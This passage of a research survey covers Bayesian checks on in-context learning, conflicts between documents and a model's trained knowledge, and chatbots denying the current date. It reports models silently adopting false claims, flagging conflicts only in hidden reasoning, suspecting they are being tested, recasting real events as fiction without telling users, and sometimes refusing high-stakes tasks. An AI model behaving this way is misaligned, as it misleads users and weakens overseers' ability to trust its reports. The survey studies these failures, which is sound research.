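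Chlon, Khamis and colleagues argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025) that this test is too strict. They accept that reordering examples changes a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian inference, but they measure how much accuracy the model loses. They tested Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, and mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into its predictions to avoid extreme probabilities. After 256 binary symbols, its log loss was higher than that of exact Bayesian predictions by 0.020 bits per symbol in the 7B version and 0.011 in the 14B version. The model's predictions were also closer to Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies.

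This is good support for using in-context learning to predict the next item, but weaker support for using it to generate long extensions. If the loss stayed at 0.020 bits per step, it would add up to 0.2 bits over 10 generated examples and 4 bits over 200. At 4 bits, a typical Bayesian continuation would be about 16 times less probable under the model than it should be.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the drift reduced accuracy from 78% when the model answered once to 50% when the researchers used the sequence of repeated answers. Putting five independently sampled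 answers in the prompt beforehand restored accuracy to 78%. Fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions also reduced the drift.

Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference. For example, a model that ignored its prompt and always gave the same probabilities would satisfy the property. Kim and colleagues also found that enforcing it did not always improve calibration. *Position* (2026), which argues for Bayesian control of AI agents, adds that the results of such tests can depend on how researchers write the prompt.

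Explicit reasoning also helps in ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds from *From Prompts to Posteriors* in which a model classifies fictional proteins from experimental results. Modern reasoning models calculated exact posteriors and remained consistent over more than ten data points. When they could run code, they also approximated posteriors that have no simple formula. But the researchers fixed the prior, so the results show only that these models can apply Bayes' rule to a prior they are given. The models may not treat the expectations they absorbed in training the same way.

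### The same evidence can carry different weight

Two models can make the same prediction and still react differently to contradictory evidence. A person who has seen one head in two tosses and a person who has seen 20 heads in 40 both predict heads with probability one half, but the next toss should change the first person's estimate much more.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this resistance in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model a record of coin tosses, added new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the old ones were worth. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones. When the prompt listed the old tosses one by one, they were worth between 20 and 53 new ones, depending on the model. When the prompt gave only the numbers of heads and tails, the range was 9 to 151. The largest models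 came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

These differences can noticeably change an estimate. Suppose 32 of 64 tosses in the old record were heads, and 12 of 16 new tosses are heads. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would estimate the probability of heads at 55%. An observer who counted the old record as 20 tosses would estimate 61%, and one who counted it as 151 would estimate 52%.

When the models wrote out the counts while reasoning, the 64 tosses had the effect of 58 to 67 tosses in either format. However, the answers followed the written count even when it was wrong, so reasoning moved the risk of error to the counting step.

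A predictive check on raw records may not apply to a system that compresses those records into a summary. The summary can preserve the model's current answer but make that answer far too easy or too hard to change with new evidence.

### Does a model use the prior it states?

An analyst could avoid much of this difficulty if she could ask a model for its prior. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tested whether the prior a model states matches the one it uses. They first asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient in a linear model, for example one that predicts heart disease from a patient's measurements. They then combined the replies to 100 wordings of the request into one stated prior.

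To estimate the prior a language model was using, researchers told it to act as a linear model and predict outcomes for 25 random inputs, without any training examples. They then found the coefficients that best reproduced these predictions, and repeated the procedure many times.

The two priors differed on all five medical data sets. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the gap ranged from 0.15 for an underactive thyroid to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The priors in use often centred near zero, so they contained less medical knowledge than the stated ones. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has this knowledge but cannot apply it when making predictions directly.

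They also gave the model real training examples and compared its updated coefficients with the correct Bayesian update of the prior in use. These matched for diabetes but not for heart disease. On two other data sets, the model stopped predicting linearly, so the comparison was unreliable. This evidence comes from one older model used in an unusual role, but it shows that a sensible stated prior does not guarantee sensible predictions.

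Imposing a different prior may not work either. In simulated trust games, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compared the beliefs models stated with their later behavior. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.50 with the model's own beliefs and 0.30 when the researchers supplied slightly altered ones. For the 8B version, it fell from 0.40 to −0.14.

Stronger models state beliefs that match their decisions more closely. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision, which could be to make no diagnosis. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient, adding the decision should not improve predictions of the true condition. Adding it improved predictions in all 16 combinations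 of model and medical task, but reduced the error by only about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for the weaker Llama-4 Scout.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked language models 16 questions about each case in medical screening, a hidden-role game and forecasts of social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from combining the other answers. It was a much poorer guide to weak models. In two mid-range models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning text the model generated first, so a single stated probability is only one sample of the probabilities the model might state.

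Both studies examine a model's beliefs about a particular case after it has read the evidence, so they do not show how much of a belief came from the learned prior and how much from the prompt. AutoElicit's main method is more reliable for an analyst who needs a prior she can test. It puts the language model's stated prior into an ordinary linear model and updates it by Bayes' rule. In predicting urinary tract infections, this method reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in data collection than an uninformative prior did. Because the prior is explicit, the analyst can also apply the standard tests for prior-data conflict.

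### What the check needs in practice

To compute the generative p-value, an operator needs the probabilities the model assigns to real text. A service that returns only generated text does not provide them. With a reasoning model, the operator would also have to average over many possible chains of reasoning, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it.

The operator also has to sample repeatedly. With 64 real examples in the prompt, 10 generated examples and 20 rounds, one p-value requires 20 × (10 + 64) = 1,480 generated examples, plus the scoring. This is feasible as a test before deployment or for a large batch of similar documents, but running it for every user request would take a lot of computation.

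Because the held-out examples must include correct responses, the operator could simply count the model's errors on them instead. For classification, counting errors is easier and measures what she wants to know. The p-value is more useful for open-ended responses, where many answers may be acceptable and there is no simple way to count errors.

The examples must also be exchangeable. That assumption is reasonable for a batch of insurance claims, but not for a conversation, where each message depends on the previous ones, or for records from a period in which the world changed. When a user shows a chatbot a single news report about an event the model has never encountered, there are no comparable examples, so the check cannot be run on the conflict between that report and what the model learned in training.

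## Do language models say so when a document contradicts what they learned?

When a user pastes a single document into a chat, often only the model's reply can alert her that the document contradicts what the model learned. Suppose a doctor asks a model to update her emergency department's protocol for stab wounds using an article she has found. The article advises draining the space around the lungs for a patient in shock with swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The correct step is to drain the fluid around the heart, and the model reliably gives that answer without the article.

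Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) built this case for *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, a study of **knowledge conflicts**, which are contradictions between what a language model learned in training and what its input says. To handle one well, a model has to detect the contradiction, choose the right side and tell the user. A model can do some of these without the others. It might write the correct treatment into the protocol without comment, so the doctor never learns that her article is wrong. It might also mention a disagreement and copy the wrong treatment anyway. Most earlier research measured only which side models chose.

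### From ignoring documents to believing them

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla et al., 2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name and found that models often kept the answer they had learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that they ignored the edited passage about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2023) used fluent passages that supported a wrong answer throughout, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, since a passage with one swapped name still contains clues to the original answer. The 2021 and 2023 studies also used different generations of models, so coherence may not explain the whole gap.

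In his own experiment, Jeripity Venkata put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In another version, the models answered first and then received the false sentence as a new source. For 100 of the questions, he told the models to use their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

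| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

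The instruction had by far the largest effect on Claude, GPT and Gemini. They can evidently disregard a document, but they follow it by default. The first column is not an error rate, because the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any document, so they often had no correct answer for the document to override. A user who states something just before asking about it may also want the model to assume it is true.

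Wording also affects whether a model accepts a false claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-weight models on about 66,000 false statements in 19 styles. The models accepted claims more readily when the user phrased them formally, cited an authority or gave a command such as "Remember that London is the capital of France." They were less receptive to hedged claims and to claims attributed to someone's brother. Discounting a hedged claim is sensible, but formal wording is a poor reason to accept a claim, since anyone can use it. The study tested short user statements rather than documents. Larger models tended to resist the false statements better than smaller ones.

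### How often models disclose the conflict

Luo and colleagues wanted to test conflicts on questions the models could reliably answer. They sampled 150 questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of advanced multiple-choice questions. They kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that all five models in the study answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the open-weight models Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

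A language model then expanded each wrong answer into a confident text, without marking it as wrong. Another model rewrote the text as a social media post, an encyclopaedia-style article with references, and an academic paper.

The first experiment used multiple-choice questions on a separate sample that combined the encyclopaedia-style articles with passages from two older benchmarks. Again, all five models could reliably answer the questions correctly without the passages. Each model was given a false passage, wrote two to four sentences of justification and picked an answer. The models usually picked the passage's answer on every data set except FaithEval, whose passages make openly counterfactual claims. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, although every prompt contained one. The models were misled most often, and flagged the conflict least often, on the psychology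 articles.

Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways models fail. In **silent adoption**, the more common failure, the model follows the false document without mentioning a conflict. In **flagged adoption**, most visible in the Gemini and Qwen models, it mentions the conflict but follows the document anyway. Flagged adoption is better for users because it at least gives them a reason to check.

For every model, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. This does not show that flagging the conflict causes a model to keep its answer, since an implausible passage could easily lead to both.

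Gemini and the two open-weight models flagged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer, than in the justification meant for the user. Chat products often hide this reasoning by default, so the user would not see a conflict flagged only there. Claude, however, flagged far more conflicts in its justification than in its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning or only the justification would therefore miss many flags.

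A related gap appears when two instructions contradict each other. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether they could satisfy both, models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses. When doing an ordinary task under the same instructions, they acknowledged it in 22%, mentioned some tension in another 36% and gave no sign of it in 42%. An inability to recognise the conflict therefore cannot explain all of the silence in that setting.

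### What happens on realistic tasks

In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues placed the false documents in requests like the doctor's. In a low-stakes version, the user asked for help with personal study notes on chest injuries, and in a high-stakes version, the user asked for an update to the emergency department's protocol. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each response did the task, flagged the conflict, corrected the claim and made clear which statements came from the document.

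Luo and colleagues expected a well-designed model to comply less often and flag conflicts more often when the stakes were higher, the document looked more credible or the topic was riskier. None of the five models did so consistently. Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 complied less often when the stakes were high, and none flagged conflicts much more often. Responses were also less clear about which claims came from the document when the document was more formal, which is where readers may need that information most.

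GPT-5.4 usually did the task and had the highest rate of corrections. Sonnet 5 refused more high-stakes tasks than the other models, but when it complied, it was less likely to flag a conflict. A doctor who had seen Sonnet 5 refuse to use a bad article might wrongly assume that the next article was sound because the model complied.

Refusals were often useful. Of the 74 that the researchers read, only 9 gave the user nothing. In others, the model offered to draft a corrected version, listed several ways to proceed, or corrected the text.

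The models flagged conflicts less often when the document was more plausible. The five models rated each encyclopaedia-style article from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already established). They flagged the conflict in nearly all responses to the least plausible articles, but in only about 25% of responses to the most plausible ones. Over the same range, the share of responses that complied rose from about 80% to nearly all, mostly because of Sonnet. The models therefore warned least often about the errors that users are least likely to catch.

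The same five models produced the ratings, so this result partly means that models flag what they recognise as wrong. It is still troubling because every model had answered the underlying questions correctly without the documents. Luo and colleagues also found cases where a model rated a document as fully plausible but objected when asked to use it.

The tests used no system prompt, which is the set of instructions a company gives a model before users interact with it. A simple instruction to report contradictions might considerably raise how often models report them, but it could also increase false alarms. Even without one, the models occasionally flagged a conflict in documents written from the correct answer, though some of those documents may have contained other errors.

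### The right choice depends on how often documents are wrong

Even a model that detects every conflict must still choose between the document and what it learned in training. This problem is common in **retrieval-augmented generation** (RAG), where a system searches for documents and adds them to the model's prompt. In May 2024, for example, a search engine's AI told users to put glue in pizza sauce after retrieving a joke from a forum. Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule, such as always trusting the document, can be right in every deployment.

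Suppose a model's memory is wrong on 30% of questions, while documents from a hospital library are wrong 5% of the time and documents from an open forum are wrong 60% of the time. Assume that memory and documents err independently and never give the same wrong answer.

In the library, the document is right and the model's memory is wrong on 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of questions. The reverse is true on 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%, and both are wrong on 1.5%. The sources disagree in all three cases, or 33.5% of questions, so the document is right in 28.5/33.5 = 85% of disagreements. The same calculation gives 17% for the forum. The table adds a case where documents are as unreliable as the model.

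| Documents wrong | Document right when the two disagree | Memory right when the two disagree | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 10% | Follow the document |
| 30% | 41% | 41% | Abstain |
| 60% | 17% | 58% | Keep the learned answer |

The last column uses Pham Van and Tran's scoring, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these scores, a system should answer only if its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right.

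The general argument has the same form. Let π be the share of documents that are right. If a rule takes no account of π, its average score is

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

where S(1) is its score when documents are right and S(0) its score when they are wrong. This is a straight line in π. A system that knows π can use whichever rule is best at that value, so its score is at least as high as every line. A fixed rule can match it in some deployments but loses wherever another rule would be better. The argument assumes that deployments differ only in how often documents are right, not in what right and wrong documents look like.

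Pham Van and Tran also show that the size of a disagreement between a model and a document does not indicate which is right. AdaCAD, an existing method, compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the document, and gives the document more influence when they differ more. When Llama-3.1-8B was given wrong documents, the average weight AdaCAD gave them was 0.345 if the model knew the answer and 0.343 if it did not. On 267 questions that Llama could answer unaided, adding a wrong document led to wrong answers 19.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 69.7% with AdaCAD. With correct documents, AdaCAD had the best score of any method they tested.

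### Writing down what the model knows first

Pham Van and Tran tested these ideas on GRACE, a benchmark they built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It pairs each question with several versions of the same list of facts, including one that supports the right answer and one that supports a wrong answer. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model sees the question and the listed facts but does not answer yet. It writes notes that confirm, contradict or add to the facts from its own knowledge. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
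2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, and attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure".
3. The model reads everything again and states separately what the context says, what it knows and whether the two conflict.
4. A trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts it for π, and abstains if none exceeds 50%.

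The adjustment in step 4 multiplies the odds of any answer taken from the context. The researchers trained the selector on data where 25% of contexts were right, or odds of 1 to 3. If an operator says that 90% are right, or odds of 9 to 1, the adjustment multiplies the answer's odds by 27, so an answer that the selector rated at 50% rises to 96%.

The notes made both models much more accurate on questions that they could answer unaided but that came with a wrong context. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 8.2% of these correctly with an ordinary prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge, and 67.0% with the notes. Llama-3.1-8B went from 12.0% to 32.2%. When they failed under the ordinary prompt, Qwen mostly copied the wrong fact, while Llama mostly abstained.

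The system also flagged a conflict in 76.9% of wrong contexts with Qwen and 45.6% with Llama. Qwen gave a wrong answer without any warning in 69.2% of wrong contexts under the ordinary prompt and 11.1% under the system, though this comparison favors the system because the ordinary prompt asked only for a short answer. The system also flagged a conflict in 12.7% of correct contexts with Qwen and 14.2% with Llama. The researchers did not test whether people read such warnings or act on them.

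Results outside GRACE were weaker. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system with Llama beat most other methods but did worse than one that ignored the document. Its selector was overconfident there, assigning an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the models' own knowledge was poor, Qwen did better with the ordinary prompt.

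The operator also has to supply π, which she can't determine from a single document. She could estimate it by checking a sample by hand, but the estimate would become outdated if the sources changed or someone started planting false pages. A rough estimate may sometimes be enough. On the full GRACE mixture, the system's overall score changed little for π between 0.1 and 0.5.

### Asking a model to abstain or to check

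It takes much less effort to tell the model to abstain when its documents are inadequate. Setiawan (2026) tried this with three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. He took a passage that contained the answer to a question, replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, and mixed the passage with four others that did not contain the answer. In one passage, for example, he changed the name of the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

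When none of the passages contained the answer, the models followed the instruction to abstain and answered at most 1% of questions. With the misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and data set. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step first reduced the answer rate only to 37.8%.

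Setiawan attributes this to the instruction, under which the models had to judge whether the passages contained enough information, not whether it was true. A misleading passage does contain enough information. His results are weaker evidence about knowledge conflicts, because the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. In most cases, they had no correct answer for the passage to contradict.

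He also tried a direct conflict check, in which the model answers once with the passages and once without them. It abstains if the answers differ and it is confident in the one it gave without the passages. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also rejected 49.8% of the questions that the models had answered correctly with good passages. When a separate model tested whether any passage contradicted the unaided answer, that loss fell to 31.0%, and the share of misleading questions answered was similar, at 14.0%. Neither version helps when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage.

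*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model received 500 questions that invite popular misconceptions, each with the misconception as its retrieved document, and answered 15.0% correctly. Accuracy rose to 62.0% when the model was told to state the document's answer and its own, compare them, find the claim responsible for any conflict, and then decide on an answer.

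On a broader set of questions, these steps raised accuracy with false contexts from 63.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it with correct contexts from 84.9% to 67.2%. If all errors are equally bad, the procedure helps only when more than about 54% of contexts are false. That is far more than most operators would tolerate, so it makes more sense to reserve the procedure for suspicious documents. A single instruction to override the context when it contradicts established facts raised accuracy with false contexts to 73.5%, about two thirds of the full procedure's gain.

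The written comparison may not determine the answer. When Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it would trust the context completely and that no conflict existed, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The inserted sentence hardly affected three Claude models, though they did 2 to 5 points better with the procedure than without it. A model's statement about how it resolved a conflict can therefore accompany a better answer without causing it.

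### Can activations reveal a conflict that the text omits?

When a model silently adopts a document's claim, it may have missed the conflict, or it may have registered the conflict and not mentioned it. Researchers cannot tell which from the text alone, so some look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a **probe**, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether the input contains a conflict.

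*Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the 13th layer of Llama-3-8B detected conflicts with about 80% accuracy. At that accuracy, most of the probe's flags would be wrong if conflicts were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents contradict the model, and the probe is right 80% of the time on documents with and without conflicts. It would flag 40 of the 50 real conflicts and 190 of the other 950 documents, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

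A probe may also learn something specific to its training examples. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) tested whether a probe trained on conflicts in code generation could recognise conflicts in other areas. It found no strong general signal that a linear probe could read, although one began to emerge in larger models. An operator would probably need to train and test a probe on the kinds of documents her system receives.

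Unanswerable questions provide better evidence of a gap between models' internal signals and their answers. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of each response, they subtracted the model's score for the likeliest first word of an abstention from its score for the likeliest first word of an answer. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this difference was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

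Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network's components. Those in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and those in later layers pushed it towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small classifier applied directly to these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference. The models therefore had usable information about what they did not know that their answers did not reflect.

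A contradicting document may work differently from an unanswerable question because it supplies an answer. Pham Van and Tran cite a more directly relevant finding by Zhao and colleagues in 2025, that a model can contain both the document's answer and the learned one while its output gives only one. A direct test would run a probe on cases like those of Luo and colleagues, where a model adopts the document's answer without mentioning the conflict. If the probe detected the conflict, developers could concentrate on getting models to disclose it. Otherwise, the check would have to come from outside the model, for example from a second source.

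## Why do chatbots deny the current date and recent events?

The models in the previous section usually followed false documents. Chatbots also make the opposite mistake by rejecting true reports of events that happened after their training data ended.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, which Fortune (2025) reported on 18 November 2025. He told the model that the year was 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his account. When he showed the model news articles and images, it replied that he had made them with AI, and it listed supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. After he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. "My internal clock was wrong,"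 it wrote, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 had done something similar that spring. In a developer forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, a user uploaded four pages about events in early 2025. The model described the pages as consistent with the user's date of 31 March 2025, but still gave the current date as June 2024.

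The second incident came after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Hours later, Brian Barrett of WIRED magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. Barrett asked Marcus for an explanation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

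These failures differ in that Gemini rejected evidence it had been shown, while ChatGPT denied an event it apparently had not looked up. WIRED blamed ChatGPT's training data, which for that version ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an article from a journalism research centre at Columbia University, instead blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. When the centre asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

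Search did not always help. In a Republic World (2026) test published the same day, ChatGPT found news reports of the capture but presented them as speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. Marcus thought OpenAI had fixed the problem within hours, but *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) shows a blogger still arguing with ChatGPT about the capture three months later. These reports fit inconsistent searching better than a lasting fix.

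### Why forgery can look likelier than a later date

Nobody has shown what happened inside Gemini 3, but Bayes' rule suggests an explanation. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.01% to the year being 2025 and 99.99% to it being 2024. Suppose also that, if it is 2025, users who dispute the date produce articles from that year half the time. If it is 2024, they produce invented ones 1% of the time, as a joke, a story or a test.

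The articles are 50 times more likely if it is 2025 than if it is not, so they are good evidence for 2025. But the odds of 2025 started at 1 to 9,999, so the articles raise them only to about 1 to 200, and forgery remains by far the better explanation.

Further articles add little evidence, because someone who forges one can forge more. If a forger would supply each additional article 90% of the time and an honest user always would, the model would need about 50 more to reach even odds that the user is honest.

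A search that the model runs itself is stronger evidence, since the user can't easily fake the results. If a search in 2024 would return matching pages from 2025 only once in 100,000 cases, the odds shift to 500 to 1 in favour of 2025, much as Gemini changed its answer after one search. The odds don't shift this way if the model also thinks the search results might be part of a test. The last row of the table assumes that a tenth of the forgeries are such tests.

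| What the model has seen | Odds of 2025, starting from 0.01% | Odds of 2025, starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9,999 | 19 to 1 |
| The user's articles | 1 to 200 | 950 to 1 |
| The articles and its own search | 500 to 1 | 95 million to 1 |
| The same, if some tests fake the search results | 1 to 20 | 9,500 to 1 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the fault could lie in the prior. Every step in the second column is correct, so more careful reasoning from the same prior would only produce a more detailed explanation of how the evidence was forged. This is like attributing the earlier reading of 10 to a faulty instrument when the world has changed.

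The 95% in the third column is, if anything, too low, because all conversations with a released model take place after its training data ended. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026, so the data were about five months old at release. Yet the training text was all written before the cutoff, and none of it treats a later date as the present, which may be how a model acquires such a bad prior.

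Some suspicion is justified. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (Eurovision News Spotlight) documents fake pictures of a real event, so a model could correctly reject a picture and still be wrong about the event. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. A model trained to accept whatever users show it would lose this ability.

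### Two versions of the current year

The calculation treats the model's belief about the date as a single probability. But van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University found at least two separate notions of the current year in language models (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, 2026).

The researchers measure the **associative current year** from verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after "In 2040 there", it should predict "will". The associative current year is the first year for which past-tense verbs are less probable than present and future ones. The **declarative current year** is the average of the model's answers to ten differently worded prompts for the current year.

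The year implied by a model's verb tense and the year it states come from different stages of training. In 13 base models, which had only learned to predict text, the year implied by verb tense was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The stated year was erratic at that stage. OLMo2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, gave years that averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15. It settled on 2023 only after fine-tuning on example conversations. When the researchers removed the examples containing years, it settled on 2021.

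They then tried to change both the year the model stated and the year its verb tense implied, using the system prompt "The current year is" followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In a version of OLMo2-1B they had fine-tuned with prompts of this kind, the stated year matched the prompt for 94.6% of the target years. The year implied by verb tense matched for only 1.7% and stayed between 2019 and 2030. These figures are for one small model, and results for other models varied widely.

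| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Verb-tense year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Fine-tuning did little better. The researchers shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data by a constant for each of eight target years. The year the model stated was within one year of every target, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched only the 2029 target. The implied year was close for 2017 and 2041 and stayed at 2022 when the target was 2223.

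They also edited the weights directly. An edit aimed at verb tense brought the year implied by the model's verb tense within six years of each of the eight targets, but the model still stated the year as 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year made it match all eight targets, but left the year implied by verb tense between 2020 and 2023.

A chatbot could therefore answer "2026" when asked for the year and still handle other text as if it were 2023. The study did not test for denials, so whether this contributes to them is unknown. The percentages may also overstate the problem in ordinary use, where the date has to move by a year or two rather than centuries. When the prompt gave 2029, the year implied by OLMo2-1B's verb tenses did move to 2029.

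A model's factual knowledge can imply yet another date. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked base OLMo2 models about recurring events, such as which city had most recently hosted the Summer Olympics. The models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data for 4% of the prompts and an older one for 81%. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a paper on using language models to test investment strategies on past data, reports a similar lag in Llama-3.3-70B. The model's accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, although its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. The model still claimed knowledge of events up to early 2023, so asking a model where its knowledge ends is unreliable. Frontier models, by contrast, claimed less knowledge than they had.

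### Real events as hypotheticals

Some users saw the public version of Gemini 3 doubt the date in its reasoning, even though its system prompt gave the right one. Mowshowitz's review includes an example from Alice Blair, who asked the model to edit her newsletter about AI. In its reasoning, the model called 18 November 2025 an "implied future date", doubted that GPT-5 existed and decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

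Three months later, the blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) found the same pattern with search turned on. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning, it described the search results as looking like "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded that the results were simulated and that it was probably in a test, citing the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as evidence. Even so, its answers were nearly always reasonable.

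A user who sees only such an answer gets correct information but no warning that the model's assumptions conflicted with the evidence. The harm is more visible when the model acts on its doubts. *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, by raoul, describes how a user of Google's coding tools showed Gemini a picture of a log with a 2026 date, and the model mistook the date for a bug.

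A model's assumption that it is being tested seems to work like its assumption about the date, but it is harder to correct. A search can show what year it is, but not whether the search tool is itself part of a test, because a good test looks like ordinary use. Blair reports that Gemini often searched for signs that it was in a simulation and became more convinced that it was, as one would expect from the last row of the odds table.

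The two assumptions also differ in how often they are true, since the date is always later than a released model's training cutoff but only some conversations are tests. Developers run models in simulated environments, so it is reasonable for a model to assign some probability to being tested. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that models are getting better at recognising evaluations. A model that was good at this would give a low probability during ordinary work. Gemini gave Blair figures between 10% and 65% on a casual coding task, which seems to reflect a high prior more than skill at recognising tests. But this is one user's experience, and the probability a model states on request may not be the one that guides its behaviour.

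Explanations for these denials are still conjecture. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini so heavily on evaluations that it began treating every situation as one, and that this behavior persisted because it raised test scores. A commenter in a discussion of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests that the denials are a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which attackers plant text that misleads a model about its situation. Both ideas are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either. Google could test them by comparing copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training.

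### What might fix it

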